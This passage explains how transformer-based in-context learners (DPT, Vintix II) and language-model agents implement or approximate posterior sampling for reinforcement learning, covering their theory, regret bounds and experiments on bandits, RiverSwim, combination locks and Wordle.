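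The commuter's ten towns show why this leads to posterior sampling. Under her learned prior, one trip with the bridge open raised the probability that the lane is better to 85%. Suppose a designer generates a million towns from that prior and keeps the records that contain one trip with an open bridge. The lane is better in 85% of them. Training rewards the network for accurate probabilities, so it learns to assign 85% probability to the lane being better. An agent that samples its road from the network's probabilities then takes the lane 85% of the time, as PSRL would.

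In general, a perfectly trained network predicts action *a* with probability

$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid D)\; \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

where τ ranges over tasks and $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for τ. Drawing an action from *M* is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for it. The prior is the distribution of the training tasks.

In tasks with many steps, this amounts to drawing a new task at every step, which fails in the two-ended chain. Lee and colleagues therefore analysed a version that also receives the states and actions of the current episode and learns to treat those actions as optimal. Once the agent has gone left, the network treats this as evidence that going left is optimal, so the agent continues left. The actions over a whole episode then have the same distribution as under PSRL. However, their experiments on MDPs used the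 simpler version.

The proof of this equivalence rests on two main assumptions:

- The network has learned the probabilities in its training distribution exactly, for every possible input.
- Whoever collected the training transitions chose actions using only what they had observed in that task. If an expert who knew the task chose them, the network can also learn from the choices themselves, as iPSRL does from demonstrations.

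Lee and colleagues also derive a regret bound for finite MDPs. If no task is more than *C* times as common in testing as in training, average regret is at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

This is *C* times the 2013 bound for PSRL. If one kind of task makes up 1% of training and 10% of testing, *C* is at least 10. If a task occurs in testing but never in training, *C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) develops a theory that includes DPT as a special case.

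### How DPT performs on new tasks

Lee and colleagues first trained DPT on bandits with five actions, each with an average reward chosen at random between 0 and 1. Across 500 choices in new bandits, it had about the same regret as Thompson sampling and a standard optimistic algorithm, although nobody had trained it to explore. It also still worked when rewards were noisier than in training.

In another test, the actions' rewards were related through hidden features. The training data came from Thompson sampling that treated the actions as unrelated. DPT still learned the relationship and did almost as well as an algorithm that was given the features. It can therefore learn a better prior than the one used to collect its data.

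The MDP experiments used Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent receives a reward only at an unknown goal. DPT was trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Given records of random movement with an average total reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5. When it had to explore for itself, it learned faster than Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a transformer to imitate the learning histories of another algorithm. DPT needs the best action for every training example, but in this task the actions of an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning worked nearly as well.

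The network did better on the 20 held-out goals than the theory can explain, because a prior over only the 80 training goals would give the others zero probability. It must have generalised to the rest of the grid, which is useful but means the designer does not know exactly what prior it learned. The held-out goals were also very similar to the training goals. According to *In-Context Curiosity* (2025), DPT generalises well only if its training data are diverse and exploratory. The paper adds a measure of uncertainty to the training, which narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar bandits.

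In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger version, with 928 million parameters, on over 700 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten fields, including robotics, driving and heating control. A new output layer lets the network draw continuous actions from complicated distributions. On several groups of training tasks, the agent nearly matched its demonstrators in the first episode without any data from the task, which is a large jumpstart.

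Polubarov and colleagues also held back 46 tasks from training. On a scale where a random agent scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, the agent scored 102% on the new driving tasks, and 78%, 92% and 100% on three groups of control tasks. It got these scores with up to 2,500 transitions of expert demonstrations in each new task. They are impressive evidence of transfer, but they show how well the agent learns from an expert, not how well it explores.

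### Do trained networks really sample from a posterior?

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on trained networks. They derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet in a bandit problem.

In a simple bandit, the posterior depends only on how often the agent has tried each action and what rewards each action produced, so reordering the observations should not change the action probabilities.

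The agent's action probabilities must also not drift in a predictable direction. Under the uniform prior, the commuter's chance of taking the lane was 1/3 at first. After one trip, it was 5/9 if the bridge was open and 1/9 if it was closed. She considers the two outcomes equally likely, so her expected chance after the trip is still 1/3. If it were higher, she would expect to favour the lane more after the trip, and should already do so now. The same must hold for a network that imagines future observations using its own predictions. Because DPT predicts only actions, Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards.

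DPT and both variants consistently violated the first condition, and the variants also violated the second. This happened in three kinds of bandits, even when the networks performed almost as well as Thompson sampling. Forcing a network to ignore the order of its observations did not remove the violations.

These tests check whether an average difference is zero, so DPT can fail them by departing only slightly from the theory. It may still explore well, but PSRL's regret bounds do not automatically apply to a trained network. A designer has to test such an agent in the tasks where it will be used, because neither its prior nor its way of updating is exactly what the theory assumes.

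### PSRL built from language-model calls

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, took the opposite approach. Instead of hoping that a network has learned posterior sampling, they assigned each step of PSRL to a separate call to a language model:

1. Before each episode, one call reads a written description of what the agent knows and does not know, and generates a specific hypothesis about the task.
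2. At every step, another call picks the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. After the episode, a third call rewrites the description to include what happened.

The written description takes the place of the posterior. In the word game Wordle, for example, it might list letters that the hidden word contains and positions that remain open, and the hypothesis is a single word that fits. The designer can write the prior in ordinary language. An episode of *H* steps takes *H* + 2 language-model calls. Each attempt at a three-digit lock is a three-step episode, so eight attempts take 40 calls, which cost about 11 cents.

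The experiments compared this agent with three others. In-Context Policy Iteration uses language models to simulate the results of each action and picks the best action. In-Context Reinforcement Learning (ICRL) shows the model some or all of its past episodes and asks for an action. Reflexion asks the model to write itself advice after each episode. Most experiments had 20 to 40 trials, and the standard model was GPT-4o.

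| Task | Set-up | Result for the PSRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Five actions, 100 choices; one succeeds 60% of the time, the rest 40% | Less regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only with extra randomness |
| Customer service | 20 turns to solve a customer's problem | No other agent significantly better; far ahead once the prior included the true solution |
| RiverSwim, three states | Episodes of 6 steps | Nearly constant losses with GPT-4o; as good as ordinary PSRL with o1-mini |
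| RiverSwim, four states | Episodes of 20 steps | Constant losses even with o1-mini |
| Combination lock | Three different digits, eight attempts | Less regret than the other three agents |
| Wordle | Five different letters, six attempts | Less regret than the other three agents |

The bandit experiment shows that a language model asked for a random sample does not necessarily produce one. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. At temperatures of 1 or below, the sample often favoured the action with the most successes so far, so the agent hardly explored in many trials. At 1.2, the agent behaved much more like Thompson sampling. Its lower regret is weak evidence, as Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge, because they ran only 20 trials. The earlier paper *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) proved a Bayesian regret bound for a language-model agent by assuming that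 the agent could sample from its posterior. The bandit results show that designers have to check this assumption.

The strongest results come from the lock and Wordle. In both, the agent learns after each digit or letter whether it is correct, misplaced or absent. The lock has 720 possible codes, so a random guess succeeds about 0.14% of the time. Nobody told the PSRL agent to explore, but every new hypothesis had to fit what the agent knew, which led it to try new combinations. In early episodes, Reflexion often advised only trying untested digits, without a plan for doing so. In-Context Policy Iteration never saw a reward and ended up acting at random.

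### What the language model's prior contributes

The customer-service task shows the effect of the prior most clearly. GPT-4o first wrote a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the list omitted the true solution, which effectively gave it zero prior probability. Arumugam and Griffiths then gave GPT-4o the true solution as one possibility and let it choose that solution's probability. With this prior, the agent did far better than the others.

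This shows how much a missing hypothesis can hurt performance, but it is not a clean test of posterior sampling, because a short list that is certain to contain the answer is a big advantage in a task where the agent could suggest almost anything. Separating the two effects would require giving the other agents the same list.

### Where the agent failed, and the effect of better models

In the shortened RiverSwim, GPT-4o misread probabilities, planned badly and occasionally forgot a transition it had already learned. Telling it in advance what happens when the agent swims downstream helped in many trials but not enough. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, lowered regret to the level of ordinary PSRL. The same change made little difference to Reflexion and worsened ICRL, which found the best policy in only about a quarter of trials.

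Adding one more state made the agent fail again. The written posterior still gave some probability to transitions that do not exist, and the model often preferred the small reward downstream even when its hypothesis about the river was accurate. A three-state trial cost $7.50 with o1-mini and $0.90 with GPT-4o. Ordinary PSRL solves RiverSwim on a laptop at almost no cost, so the task is useful as a test of the method but not as an application. Arumugam and Griffiths expect better models to fix these failures. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the three-state limit is weak evidence of what the method can do now.

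In Wordle, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved every agent that used it. But even the best rival agent with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than the PSRL agent with GPT-4o. This suggests that the algorithm's structure can matter as much as a better model, at least in tasks where exploration is the main difficulty.

Even with a perfect language model, PSRL would not read a sign just to gain information. In the lock task, it guesses only codes that could be correct. Once it knows one digit and its position, it repeats that digit in every guess, so it can test only two new digits at a time, while a deliberately wrong guess could test three.

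Arumugam and Griffiths therefore also built an agent based on information-directed sampling, which chooses actions by weighing the reward it expects to lose against the information it expects to gain. They tested the agent on a bandit with eleven actions. One of the ten ordinary actions always pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. The eleventh action pays less than 1, but the amount reveals which ordinary action is best. The agent took the revealing action first in all ten trials and then always chose correctly. Its expected regret is about 0.85, compared with 4.5 for posterior sampling, which tries the ordinary actions one by one.

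This agent also beat the PSRL agent on the lock, but it needs two calls for every possible action at every step, for a total of 61 calls per attempt instead of five. It considers only the information it would gain immediately, so it might still miss a sign several steps away. Liu and colleagues recommend both algorithms as designs for language-model agents but describe the evidence for information-directed sampling as preliminary.

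### Written beliefs in 2026

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) offers a more principled way to keep a posterior in words. The method stores a set of written hypotheses, each weighted by how well it predicts the data. A language model proposes changes to the hypotheses, and a statistical rule determines which changes are accepted. The method is meant for prediction, but a PSRL agent could use it by drawing one hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight. The draw would come from an ordinary random number generator, which would avoid the temperature problem.

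*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should have access to its own uncertainty. For example, a driver who imagines a future in which the blind spot is empty will think a lane change is safe, but one who considers how likely it is to be empty has a reason to look first. The same criticism applies to PSRL, because a single draw doesn't show how uncertain the agent is.

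*OPINE-World* (2026) applies this idea to ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles whose rules the agent has to discover. Its agent keeps a Bayesian record of how each action affects each type of object, and explores the effects it is least sure about. It also writes programs that predict what will happen and keeps other hypotheses in plain language. The system solves 80% of the public puzzles, far more than its language model can model by itself. Unlike PSRL, it can run an experiment purely to learn the result.
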